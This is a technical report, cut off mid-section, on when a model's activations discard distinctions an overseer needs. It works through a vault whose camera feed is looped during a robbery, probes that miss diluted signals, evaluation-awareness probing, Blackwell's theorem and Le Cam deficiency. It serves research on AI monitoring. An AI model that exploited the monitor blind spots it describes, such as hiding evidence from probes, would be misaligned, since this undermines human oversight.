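# When a model's internal representations discard information overseers would need

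## How an overseer reads a model, and where information can be lost

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, and anyone with access to the network can inspect the numbers those calculations produce. Interpretability is the field that studies these numbers. An overseer, who may be a person or another program, can use them to decide whether to let a model continue. Outputs alone can be a poor guide for this decision. For example, a model that predicts what a security camera will show next may predict an ordinary picture either because all is well or because someone has spliced a recording into the feed.

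An overseer can learn from a model's internals only what the model has kept. Each stage of the calculation can discard distinctions that the previous stage held. If the internal numbers are the same for a working camera and a doctored one, no tool that reads only those numbers can tell the two cases apart. Statisticians have long studied such limits. Around 1950, David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is at least as useful as another for every decision, and his theory applies to neural networks once we specify what the overseer reads.

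### Layers, token positions and probes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each position in the sequence a vector, which is a list of numbers (thousands of them in a large model), and then updates the vectors in a series of steps called layers. These vectors are the activations discussed here.

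In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a layer as adding two updates to the vector at each position. One update comes from attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions, using weights that the model recomputes for each input. The other comes from a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately.

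In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sightline* that a small change at one position has no first-order effect on a later one unless a route of attention connects them. (Some hybrid models also use state-space layers, which carry information along the sequence by a different mechanism.) The route can run through other positions. For models whose attention reaches back over a limited window, *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) calculates that each layer still extends the possible reach by the window's length minus one. With a window of 1,000 tokens and 30 layers, the last position can in principle depend on text almost 30,000 tokens back.

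A representation means the activations at a stated layer and stated positions. To read one, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. Early probing work, which was most active between 2016 and 2019, tested whether a layer's activations revealed such things as sentence length or syntactic category. Probes are now also used for practical tasks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes take activations from every position at one layer near the middle of the model. The simplest one multiplies each position's vector by a learned set of weights to get a score, then averages the scores. If the average passes a threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue its answer. Google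 has since put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini.

### From the vault to the decision

A small example makes the whole path concrete. It simplifies the SmartVault, a thought experiment from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A vault holds a diamond on a pedestal, with a camera pointed at it and an automatic system running the doors and sensors. The vault is in one of three states, where a state is the fact about the world that the overseer's decision depends on:

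- S: the diamond is safe and the camera is live (probability 0.90).
- L: a robber has taken the diamond in full view of the live camera (probability 0.05).
- F: a robber has taken the diamond, and the camera feed is a loop of old footage (probability 0.05).

A model receives recent camera frames and a log of actions in the vault, and predicts the next frame. That frame will show a diamond in S and F, and an empty pedestal in L. The log contains enough information to determine the state, but it is too long and technical for the overseer to follow. The overseer therefore reads the model's activations, then either approves or halts. The right choice is to approve in S and halt in L and F.

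Information reaches the overseer through a chain of steps: state of the vault → frames and log → first layer → later layers → probe reading → approve or halt. Each step can use only what the previous step passed on. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sets up almost the same chain for language models in general, from full context to input to internal representation to output, and information can be lost at every link. The underlying result is the data processing inequality, which states that further processing of a signal can reduce or preserve the information it carries about the state, but cannot increase it. Information here means the average amount of uncertainty about the state that the signal removes. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves the layer-by-layer version for information about the objects in a scene.

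A distinction that matters to the overseer can vanish at three places along this path.

The information may never reach the input. If the vault example had no log and the looped footage perfectly matched live footage, S and F would produce the same inputs, and no model, however large, could tell them apart from those inputs. The overseer would need to add a source outside the network, such as another sensor or a fuller record. Majumdar similarly argues that retrieval and tool use raise the limit on reliability because they add relevant context to the input. The vault example includes the log to rule out this kind of loss.

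The model may lose the distinction between S and F during processing, so that the log contains the evidence but the activations at some layer come out alike for both. Information tends to persist because layers add to vectors instead of replacing them, but a layer can still remove a distinction exactly by writing an update that cancels it. The final step, which turns the top activations into a probability for each possible next token, also discards some detail. To measure how much that matters for predicting whether a model's answer is correct, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, trained classifiers and scored them by how often they ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Reading the activations helped only a little in these tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions, classifiers using features from the model's output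 scored 0.929, and adding the hidden activations raised the score to 0.965. On a multiple-choice test, the gain almost disappeared.

The activations may contain the information, but the probe may fail to read it. The activations then differ between S and F, but the probe returns the same answer for both. This can happen when the probe averages over positions. If a single token in a prompt of ten thousand carries the evidence, it moves the average by a ten-thousandth of its own score. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One of their remedies was to take the highest-scoring token instead of the mean, so that harmless text could not dilute the signal.

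An overseer can't tell from a blank reading which of these has happened. As Mahran (2026) explains in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, their activations must differ. But the same reading for both shows that the activations match only if the probe loses no information. An overseer who finds no trace of tampering might therefore need a second camera, a different layer or a better probe.

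### What it means for a layer to lose a distinction

A representation merges two states when its activations have the same distribution in both. A network with fixed weights gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, but the input varies within each state. Two robberies behind a looped feed leave different logs, and so do two quiet nights, so each state produces a range of activations. Merging requires the two distributions to match, which is a stronger condition than one log from S and one from F giving the same activations.

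A distinction is lost at a layer when the activations at all of its positions, taken together, merge the two states. No later layer can then recover it. For example, if layer 12 merges S and F across all its positions, layer 13 does too, because it computes its vectors only from those of layer 12 and from fixed weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, can draw on earlier tokens only at its own depth in the network. Layer 13's activations therefore also have the same distribution in S and F, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. Adding random noise along the way doesn't change this, provided the noise is independent of the state (statisticians call the result of such processing a garbling).

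An overseer needs to examine the activations at all positions together, because information can be missing from each position alone but present in the combination. Suppose the activation at one position is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the activation at a second position matches it when the feed is live and differs from it when the feed is looped. Each activation is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either case, so a probe on just one position would find nothing. Comparing the two activations reveals whether the feed is looped.

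Reading a single position is also not enough, because attention can bring in information from other positions in later layers. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Their prompts mentioned someone by name and then asked for the name. In one experiment, the position that produces the answer could attend to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never answered correctly when the window was in the first half of the network, but it was almost always correct with the best 12-layer windows in the second half. In another experiment, they blocked attention to the name within a window of 8 layers, which caused many failures in late layers but did little harm in early ones.

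The answering position therefore retrieves most of its information in the later layers. He and colleagues did not train probes, but their results suggest that a probe on that position at, say, layer 15 could fail to find the name even if the model later writes it correctly, because the information would still be at another position.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether probes can tell if a prompt looks like an evaluation or like real use. In five of six models, a probe on the last token worked best from the middle layers onward. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it worked only in the first few layers and then fell to near chance. After those layers, the model may have discarded the distinction, moved it to other token positions, or encoded it in a form the probe could not detect. For that model, the paper also reports scores averaged over every token of the prompt.

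Averaging across tokens does not always help. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), it did not harm detection of sentiment, perhaps because sentiment runs through a whole review, but it made detection of truthfulness worse. The probes in that comparison were trained only on the last token, so the result may reflect a mismatch between the probes and the other token positions more than where the model represents truthfulness.

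One complication is that some architectures let a layer reuse material from several layers further down, so later layers can still receive a distinction that one layer has dropped. Liang and colleagues leave such designs for future work. Majumdar handles a similar difficulty by counting everything the later stages can access as part of the representation, and that works here too. The other complication affects every model that generates its answer one token at a time. Computation starts again from the bottom layer at each new token, and the lower layers there can attend to the prompt's lower layers, where the distinction may still be intact. A model that has merged S and F at layer 12 across the entire prompt can therefore separate them again at layer 12 of the next token, so a claim that a layer has lost information applies only to the stretch of text it specifies.

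### Three representations of the vault

Suppose the overseer reads one full layer of the vault model, at every position. We will compare three versions of what that layer might contain.

The frame representation keeps only whether the next frame will show a diamond or an empty pedestal. The tamper representation keeps only whether the feed is looped. The noisy representation adds a flag to the frame representation. Because logs vary within each state, the model raises the flag with probability 0.8 in F, the looped-feed robbery, and 0 in L. In S, where the logs are innocent, it raises the flag by mistake with probability 0.1.

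| State | Probability | Right choice | Frame representation | Tamper representation | Noisy representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: safe, camera live | 0.90 | approve | diamond | not looped | diamond; flag with probability 0.1 |
| L: openly robbed | 0.05 | halt | empty pedestal | not looped | empty pedestal; no flag |
| F: robbed behind a looped feed | 0.05 | halt | diamond | looped | diamond; flag with probability 0.8 |

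Each of the last three columns is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. Statisticians call such a rule an experiment. The camera and the reading of a probe are experiments in the same sense.

The frame representation merges S and F, so an overseer who reads "diamond" has to make the same choice for a safe vault and for a robbery hidden by a looped feed. The tamper representation merges S and L, so the overseer can detect the hidden robbery but not the one that anybody watching the camera would see. The noisy representation merges no two states, since all three distributions differ, but a single reading can still leave the overseer in doubt. A safe vault usually produces "diamond, no flag", and so does one looped-feed robbery in five. Real networks probably have many cases like this. Mahran points out that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by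 letting them overlap, but that it then can't separate them without some interference.

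## When one representation serves every decision at least as well as another

The noisy representation of the vault contains everything in the frame representation, plus a flag that catches four in five looped-feed robberies. An overseer who distrusts the flag can ignore it, so the noisy representation is at least as good for any decision. The frame and tamper representations can't be ranked this way, because each reveals a robbery that the other does not. Blackwell's theorem gives an exact test for such comparisons. One experiment is at least as good as another for every decision if, and only if, someone who has the first can produce the second from it.

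### What the theorem states

We can write an experiment as a matrix with one column for each state and one row for each signal. Each entry is the probability of the row's signal in the column's state, so every column sums to 1 (the matrix is column-stochastic). With the columns in the order S, L, F, the frame representation has the row (1, 0, 1) for "diamond" and (0, 1, 0) for "empty pedestal". The tamper representation has (1, 1, 0) for "not looped" and (0, 0, 1) for "looped".

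An overseer garbles an experiment A by reading its signal and replacing it with another, possibly at random, without looking at the vault again. The replacement rule is a second column-stochastic matrix, G, with a column for each old signal and a row for each new one, and the garbled experiment is the product GA. For example, replacing both "diamond; flag" and "diamond; no flag" with "diamond" turns the noisy representation into the frame representation.

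A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a loss for each action in each state, and a prior, the probability of each state before any signal arrives. To choose actions based on signals, the overseer looks for the rule with the lowest expected loss. By the theorem, if there are finitely many states and signals, the lowest expected loss with A is no higher than with B in every decision problem if and only if B = GA for some column-stochastic matrix G.

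The prior doesn't affect which representation dominates another. Making a state twice as likely has the same effect on a decision as doubling all the losses in that state, so it is enough to consider every possible loss under one prior that gives each state some chance. The vault's prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 therefore don't affect the ranking.

The theorem was proved in stages. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the idea of comparing experiments by their losses from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and proved that a garbling can never do better than the original. Blackwell could prove the converse, that an experiment which never does better must be a garbling, only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that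 restriction. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, calls the result the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem.

### Why it holds

One direction has a short proof. Suppose B = GA and the overseer has a rule for acting on B. Given a signal from A, the overseer can apply G to it and then follow that rule. The resulting signal has the same distribution as B in every state, so the expected loss is the same. The best rule for A is therefore at least as good as any rule for B.

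For the converse, suppose that no G turns A into B, and consider the set of all matrices GA that garbling can produce. This set is convex because tossing a fair coin to choose between two garblings gives their average. It is also closed and bounded, and B lies outside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface separates B from the set. This surface is defined by a table of weights W, with one weight for each signal of B in each state. Multiplying W by B entry by entry and adding the results gives a lower total than doing the same with any GA.

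Now let the weights W be the losses for each action in each state, where the actions are the signals of B and all states are equally likely. An overseer who has B and takes the action matching the signal gets a lower expected loss than any rule based on A, because every such rule is one of the matrices G. So if B is not a garbling of A, B is better for at least one decision.

In the vault example, A is the frame representation and B is the tamper representation. The separating decision is whether to declare the feed "looped" or "not looped", with a loss of 1 for a false declaration. The overseer can achieve zero loss with the tamper representation. With the frame representation, the overseer must respond to "diamond" the same way in S and F, so the expected losses in those two states sum to 1.

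The order also shows up in the overseer's beliefs. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, explains that a better experiment spreads beliefs further apart while leaving their average unchanged. At the vault's prior, an overseer who reads "diamond" in the frame representation should put the chance of a hidden robbery at 5.3%. The noisy representation splits that case into one with no flag, where the chance is 1.2%, and one with a flag, where it is 31%. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 5.3%. Garbling merges separate beliefs back into their average.

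The overseer in this example has only two actions, approve and halt. Checking every two-action decision is enough to establish dominance for any number of actions if there are only two states. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) explains that with three or more states, an experiment can be at least as good as another for every choice between two actions without dominating it in Blackwell's order. A representation that is at least as good for every approve-or-halt decision could therefore be worse once the overseer has a third option, such as sending a guard to look.

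### Testing for a garbling

Given A and B, the unknowns are the entries of G. They must be non-negative, each column must sum to 1, and GA must equal B. These conditions are all linear, so a linear program can either find a suitable G or show that none exists. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) recommend this as the easiest test when the number of signals is finite.

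When A has as many signals as there are states and its columns are linearly independent, we don't need a linear program. Ordinary elimination gives one candidate for G, and we only have to check that it has no negative entries. For example, turning the noisy representation into the tamper representation would require answering "looped" with probability −1/7 after "diamond; no flag" and 9/7 after "diamond; flag". These are not valid probabilities, so no garbling exists. The noisy flag sometimes goes up in S, and no later processing can remove those false alarms while still catching every looped feed.

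Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, proved a geometric version of this test and checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Each signal becomes a point whose coordinates show how much more likely the signal is in each state than in a chosen reference state. If the points for A form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, for three states), then A dominates B exactly when every point for B lies inside or on it. Liu's version needs a reference state in which every signal can occur. The vault has no such state because "empty pedestal" occurs only in L, but elimination still works.

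The order of multiplication matters and is easy to get wrong. With states in columns, G must be to the left of A. A matrix on the right would mix the states before the measurement, so it would change the vault rather than the reading. For example, if the matrix on the right swaps L and F, multiplying the frame representation by it gives the tamper representation, and multiplying by it again restores the frame representation. A theorem with G on the right would therefore imply that the two representations are equally good, although neither can replace the other.

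Rauh and colleagues call multiplication on the right "pre-garbling" and show that it can improve an experiment. In their example, two states are equally likely, and a correct choice is worth twice as much in one as in the other. The experiment always identifies the less valuable state but identifies the more valuable one only 90% of the time. Swapping the states moves the noise to the less valuable one and raises the expected payoff from 1.4 to 1.45. Part of the confusion about which side the garbling belongs on comes from notation. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) puts states in columns and the garbling on the left, as here, whereas QuantEcon puts states in rows, so the garbling correctly goes on the right.

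Small errors can also change the test's result when the probabilities come from data. Suppose sampling error puts the chance of "diamond" in F at 0.999 for the frame representation, when the true value is 1. The frame representation will then fail the linear program's test for being a garbling of the noisy one, because the noisy one can't reproduce that 0.001. A yes-or-no test can't distinguish this trivial failure from a serious one, so a measure of distance is more useful in practice.

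### Representations without noise

If the state determines the signal, a representation just sorts the states into groups. The frame representation sorts them into {S, F} and {L}, and the tamper representation into {S, L} and {F}. Such a representation A dominates another, B, exactly when every group of A fits inside a group of B, since only then can the overseer work out B's signal from A's. Mathematicians say A's partition refines B's.

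Neither vault representation refines the other, so they are incomparable. Mahran, who models evaluators as partitions of their possible inputs, expects such partitions to usually be incomparable rather than nested.

Reading both representations separates all three states. "Diamond" with "not looped" means S, "empty pedestal" means L, and "diamond" with "looped" means F. In general, a set of noiseless monitors separates two states if at least one monitor does. This implies Mahran's rule for expanding such a set, which is that a new monitor adds something only if it separates a pair of states that all the existing monitors merge.

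A scale under the pedestal that shows whether the diamond is there would sort the states into {S} and {L, F}. It would be valuable to an overseer who has only the frame representation, because it separates S from F. It would add nothing for an overseer who already reads both representations, although it would be enough on its own for deciding whether to approve. A monitor's value depends on what the overseer already has, so a second copy of a good monitor can be worth less than a mediocre one with a different blind spot.

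For noisy monitors, the rule applies to individual inputs, not to states. The noisy representation already gives each state a different distribution, so no monitor can separate a new pair of states. A second flag with the same error rates could still help if its errors were independent of the first one's. The share of looped-feed robberies that raise no flag would then fall from one in five to one in 25. The second flag would be right about some logs that the first gets wrong, so it would separate pairs of inputs that the first treats alike. If both flags failed on the same logs, the second would be useless.

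### Layers as garblings

Taken across all positions, each layer of a standard transformer is a garbling of the one below. A later layer can't separate two states that an earlier layer has merged, because if two columns of A are identical, the same two columns of GA are identical too.

The theorem also covers losses that fall short of a merge. Suppose layer 12 identifies the vault's state perfectly and layer 13 keeps only the picture and the noisy flag. No two states have merged, but some decisions have become harder and none easier. By the same logic, the raw input serves every decision at least as well as any layer does, so an overseer with unlimited skill would use the frames and the log and have no reason to read activations. Overseers read activations because their skill is limited, and the theorem doesn't account for that limit.

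The argument applies only to whole layers, since attention can bring a single position new information from other positions. It also requires that no new information arrives from outside the model. Suppose a model whose layer 12 merges S and F calls a tool that reads the scale under the pedestal. The reading is a new measurement of the vault, so later activations are a garbling of layer 12 and the reading together, and they can separate S from F.

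Writing a new token has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because the model can use the prompt's lower layers again. Everything it then computes is still a garbling of the original frames and log, but it is no longer a garbling of layer 12 alone.

Comparing layers from two different models is much harder, because neither layer comes from the other. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) lists a practical test for this as an open problem and suggests that probes might provide one. One obstacle is that a probe's score depends on the quality of the probe as well as the representation, so a lower score on model A than on model B may be due to a poor probe on A rather than a worse representation.

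The other obstacle is that activations consist of thousands of numbers and seldom repeat exactly. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, point out that an unrestricted rule can memorise any finite set of distinct vectors. In a sample of a thousand inputs, any two representations that give each input its own vector will therefore look like garblings of each other. Li and Shen avoid this by studying a controller that receives only a few selected features of the activations, each either on or off. This leaves a small set of possible signals, which makes exact calculations possible, but the results describe only the selected features and not the full layer.

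### Measuring the shortfall

In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced deficiency, a measure of how far one experiment falls short of another. It is the smallest worst-case error that any garbling of the first experiment can achieve in imitating the second.

It needs a distance between probability distributions. We will use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries and runs from 0 to 1. For each garbling G, compare GA with B in every state and note the largest distance. The deficiency of A relative to B is the smallest value of this worst-case distance over all possible G:

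δ(A, B) = min over G of max over states s of TV(GA in s, B in s).

The deficiency is zero exactly when B is a garbling of A. It is not symmetric, because full knowledge of the vault is enough to reproduce the frame representation perfectly, but not the other way round.

To imitate full knowledge, an overseer has to read the representation and name the state. The distance in each state is the probability of naming the wrong state, and the deficiency is the lowest error rate that the overseer can guarantee in all three states.

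With the frame representation, "empty pedestal" identifies L. After "diamond", the overseer names S with probability p and F with probability 1 − p. The error rate is 1 − p in S and p in F, and p = 1/2 minimizes the larger of the two, so the deficiency is 1/2. By the same argument, any representation that merges two states has a deficiency of at least 1/2 relative to full knowledge.

The noisy representation does better. After "diamond; flag", the overseer names F. After "diamond; no flag", the overseer names S with probability x and F otherwise. In S there is no flag 90% of the time, so the error rate is 1 − 0.9x. In F there is no flag 20% of the time, so the error rate is 0.2x. The two rates are equal when x = 10/11, where both are 2/11, or about 0.18. Naming S after some of the flags would not help, because a flag is eight times as likely in F as in S, so the deficiency is 2/11.

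The deficiency δ(A, B) limits how much an overseer can lose by having A instead of B. Given any rule for B, the overseer can garble A's signal and apply the same rule. In each state, the action probabilities then differ from those under B by at most δ(A, B) in total variation, so the expected loss rises by at most δ(A, B) times the gap between the largest and smallest possible losses. If losses run from 0 to 1, then for any decision and prior, the expected loss is at most 0.5 higher with the frame representation than with full knowledge, and at most 0.18 higher with the noisy representation.

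Some decisions reach these limits. The frame representation reaches its limit when the overseer has to name the state and S and F each have probability 1/2. The noisy one reaches its limit in the same task with a prior of 2/11 on S and 9/11 on F, where a robbery is much more likely than a safe vault. At the original prior of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, an overseer who names S after every "diamond" is wrong only 5% of the time. The flag can't improve on that, since even a flagged reading comes from a safe vault more often than from a robbery (0.09 against 0.04). If we average the distance over this prior instead of taking the worst state, the deficiency is 0.05 for both representations. The flag could still change a decision in which a missed robbery is much worse than a false alarm.

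*Le Cam meets LeCun* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2014) defines deficiency with the full sum of absolute differences, which doubles the deficiencies to 1 for the frame representation and 4/11 for the noisy one. Its bound multiplies the deficiency by the largest absolute loss. This agrees with the bound above for losses between −1 and 1 and is twice as loose for losses between 0 and 1.

### Deficiency in representation learning

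Van Rooyen and Williamson asked when features learned from unlabelled data will be useful for any later task. They call features generic, with quality ε, if replacing the raw data with them never raises the expected loss by more than ε times the largest absolute loss. This must hold for every task that fits the known distribution of the data, which seems almost impossible to check because there are unlimited such tasks.

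The main result reduces all these tasks to the hardest one, which is reconstructing the original data from the features. Features have quality ε exactly when some decoder can do this with an error probability of at most ε/2. If encoders are stacked in layers, the total error probability is at most the sum of the layers' errors. This gives a theoretical reason for training autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then rebuild it.

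The result is less encouraging for oversight. A guarantee that covers every question about the input requires a nearly perfect copy of the input. A model with good reason to compress its input usually won't keep such a copy, so an overseer needs evidence about whether the model preserves the distinctions that matter.

*The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2018) builds a deficiency into the training objective. The network has an encoder, which turns the input into a representation, and a decoder, which predicts a target such as a class label. Training minimises the gap between the decoder's predictions and the true relation between input and target, plus a penalty for each bit of information the representation keeps about the input. In tests on image classification, the method gave more compressed representations than the variational information bottleneck, a standard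 alternative, with about the same predictive information. It was also more robust to corrupted images.

Banerjee and Montúfar's deficiency differs from Le Cam's. It allows processing at the decoder's input, where Blackwell's order allows it at the output. It also measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it equals the extra loss under one loss function, the logarithmic loss. Banerjee and Montúfar give an example that shows how much the two deficiencies can differ. One signal reports a fair coin toss correctly five times in six and is otherwise blank. A second signal copies the first but blanks out a fifth of what it receives, so it is blank a third of the time. The first signal is better for anyone betting on the coin, yet their deficiency between the two is zero, because a blank means the same thing in both signals, and so does a report. An overseer therefore could not conclude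 from a low deficiency of this kind that a representation supports other decisions.

### When the signal with fewer bits wins

Garbling can't raise mutual information (the quantity in the data processing inequality, measured here in bits), so a dominant experiment always has at least as many bits as the one it dominates. But an experiment with more bits doesn't always dominate, so mutual information isn't a reliable way to rank representations. Rauh and colleagues constructed several counterexamples, the first of which has three states and two signals, X1 and X2, each either 0 or 1.

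| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Probability that X1 reads 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Probability that X2 reads 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

X1 merges states 0 and 1, so it only gives evidence on whether the state is 2. X2 is exactly as good on that question, because each signal reads 0 two-thirds of the time on average when the state is not 2. X2 also helps to tell state 0 from state 1, so it seems it should be at least as good for every decision. X2 carries about 0.66 bits of information about the state, compared with 0.31 for X1.

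Suppose an agent has two actions. The first pays 1 in state 1, the second pays 1 in state 2, and neither pays anything in state 0. With X1, the agent takes the first action when X1 is 0 and the second when X1 is 1, and earns 1/2 on average. With X2, it can earn at most 3/8 on average. The extra bits in X2 mostly identify state 0, where the choice makes no difference. In state 1, X2 is 1 two times in three, which makes state 1 look like state 2.

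The Blackwell order ranks experiments only relative to a stated list of states, and the two comparisons here use different lists. This resolves what Rauh and colleagues call a paradox. X1 and X2 are equally good for any decision that depends only on whether the state is 2. The decision above depends on the difference between states 0 and 1, because the first action yields a reward in state 1 but not in state 0, so their equivalence on the coarser question does not apply to it.

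A second version of the puzzle uses only X2. If we discard everything about the state except whether it is 2, pick a new state at random from those that match, and generate X2 from the new state, the result has the same distribution as X1. Discarding information therefore seems to improve the signal. But the discarding happens before the measurement, so it is another case of multiplying on the right. It describes a different world, and an agent who has a reading of X2 can't carry it out. That would require knowing whether the state is 2, and an agent who knows that can earn 5/8 by acting on it. Rauh and colleagues also note that knowing directly whether the state is 2 would beat either signal.

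In another of their examples, X2 has no noise. The three states are equally likely, and X2 separates state 0 from the other two, which it merges. X1 reads 0 half of the time in states 0 and 1 and never in state 2. The agent can decline to bet or place a bet that wins 1 in state 1, loses 1 in state 2, and has no effect in state 0. X2 is worthless for this choice because it merges the state where the bet wins with the state where it loses. With X1, the agent can bet whenever it reads 0 and gain 1/6 on average. An overseer can likewise face a choice between a noiseless representation that merges the two states that matter and a noisy one that sometimes tells them apart.

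### Whether the order measures knowledge

Paxton describes a proposal from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, to treat the Blackwell order as a model of what an AI system knows. A representation higher in the order would count as containing more knowledge. The proposal is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the system's goals or the overseer's future questions.

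A garbling never leads to better decisions than the original, but it can lead to equally good ones. For example, the frame representation is a garbling of full knowledge, yet it is enough to predict perfectly whether the next frame will show a diamond. Paxton therefore overstates the theorem in claiming that an AI whose model of the world is a garbling of reality will make worse decisions for any objective.

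A more serious problem is that processing a signal never moves it up the order. A hard disk that stores the vault's log ranks at least as high as a guard who has studied the log and concluded the feed is looped. Yet most people would say the guard knows about the robbery and the disk doesn't. The order describes what an ideal reader could learn from a signal, not what a system has worked out.

One can also object that requiring dominance for every possible loss makes every detail a signal preserves count as useful, however trivial, because some loss rewards it. Suppose one representation identifies S, L and F perfectly but drops the last digit of a timestamp in the log, while the frame representation keeps that digit. If the digit is part of the state, neither representation dominates the other, although any guard would prefer the first.

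The natural reply is to leave the digit out of the state. If the only states are S, L and F, the first representation dominates, and no loss can depend on the digit. But much of the difficulty is then in choosing the states, and the theorem doesn't help with that. An overseer could restrict the comparison further by fixing the losses of interest or limiting the reader's computation. Someone who prefers mutual information could impose similar restrictions, so one can fairly object that relevance comes from the restrictions rather than from framing the comparison in terms of decisions.

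Even so, the two approaches can disagree after the states have been chosen, as they did when X2 carried twice as many bits as X1 but earned less. The theorem's breadth also matters less when the conclusion is negative, because merging S and F limits the overseer under every loss on the list, however many losses it contains.

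## Which oversight decisions a given representation supports

An overseer usually has one decision to make, and a representation can discard a lot of information without affecting that decision. The scale under the pedestal, for example, doesn't distinguish the two kinds of robbery, but it is still enough for choosing between approving and halting. Whether losing a distinction does any harm depends on which actions are available and how bad each mistake would be.

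### Three notions of sufficiency

Statisticians call a summary of some data sufficient when it is as good as the data themselves, but "as good" can mean several things.

The oldest notion of sufficiency, due to Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, concerns an unknown parameter. Suppose we toss a coin 100 times to estimate p, its probability of landing heads. If k tosses come up heads, the probability of the exact sequence is p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k). This depends on the sequence only through k, so the number of heads is sufficient for p, and the order of the tosses adds no information about p. In general, a summary is sufficient if the probability of the data splits into two factors, one that depends on the data only through the summary and one that doesn't depend on the parameter.

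In Blackwell's sense, one experiment is sufficient for another if it is at least as good for every decision. This agrees with Fisher and Neyman's notion when one experiment is a summary of the other. For example, someone who knows only the number of heads in a series of coin flips can put that many heads and the remaining tails in random order, which gives a sequence with the same distribution as the original, whatever the probability of heads. Bahadur (1955) proved in *A Characterization of Sufficiency* that, under certain conditions on the decision problem, rules that use only the summary can match all other rules if and only if the summary is sufficient for the parameter.

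Bayes sufficiency concerns a single decision. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) fixes one loss and one set of probabilities, and calls a representation Bayes-sufficient if someone who reads only the representation can still make the best decision. The scale is Bayes-sufficient for choosing between approving and halting, but it is not sufficient for the state of the vault in either of the other senses, because it merges L and F.

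The term also has an older and much stricter meaning, in which a statistic must lead to the same beliefs as the full data under every prior. *A Bayes but Not Classically Sufficient Statistic* (Blackwell and Ramamoorthi, 1982) showed that even this is weaker than classical sufficiency. This report always uses the term with respect to a single loss.

### The Bayes quotient

Sevetlidis's setting has an input, an outcome, and a loss for each action under each outcome. In the vault example, the input is the frames and log, and the outcome is the vault's state. For each input, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss given everything in that input. A representation is a function of the input, and a head is a rule that picks an action based on the representation. The representation is Bayes-sufficient if some head picks a best action for every input, except on a set of inputs with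 probability zero.

A representation is Bayes-sufficient if and only if at least one best rule for choosing actions depends on the input only through the representation. Sevetlidis calls this factorisation lemma elementary, but it is useful because it turns a question about losses into a question about which inputs can safely share a representation.

Suppose first that every input has just one best action. Grouping inputs by their best action gives what Sevetlidis calls the Bayes quotient. A representation is Bayes-sufficient exactly when it never merges inputs from different groups, and minimal when it also makes no distinctions within a group.

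The vault's quotient has two groups, one for inputs from S and one for inputs from L and F. The scale gives exactly these groups, so it is minimal. The frame representation isn't sufficient because "diamond" covers inputs from both groups. The noisy representation merges no two states, but it isn't sufficient either, because "diamond; no flag" also covers inputs from both groups.

Some inputs may have several best actions. If approving and halting are equally good responses to a damaged log, a representation can merge that log with either the safe logs or the robbery logs. Merging inputs is therefore harmless exactly when they all share at least one best action.

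Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, arrives at the same grouping for a system that can act, verify or abstain, and describes the underlying idea as familiar. Walsh calculates the loss from a harmful merge as the expected payoff from choosing the best action in each merged state separately, minus the expected payoff from the best single action for all of them. In Walsh's example, a system is 90% confident in two situations, but its evidence has a reliable origin in one and a doubtful origin in the other. Acting has a payoff of 0.50 in the first and −0.10 in the second, while verifying has a payoff of 0.35 in both. If the situations are equally likely, a controller with only the confidence score should always verify, for an expected payoff of 0.35. Telling the situations apart would raise the expected payoff to 0.425, so the merge loses 0.075.

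### What the vault's representations are worth

Suppose halting a safe vault has a loss of 1, approving a theft has a loss of c, and the right choice has no loss. If the probability of theft is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for halting and cp for approving, so the overseer should halt when p is above 1/(1 + c).

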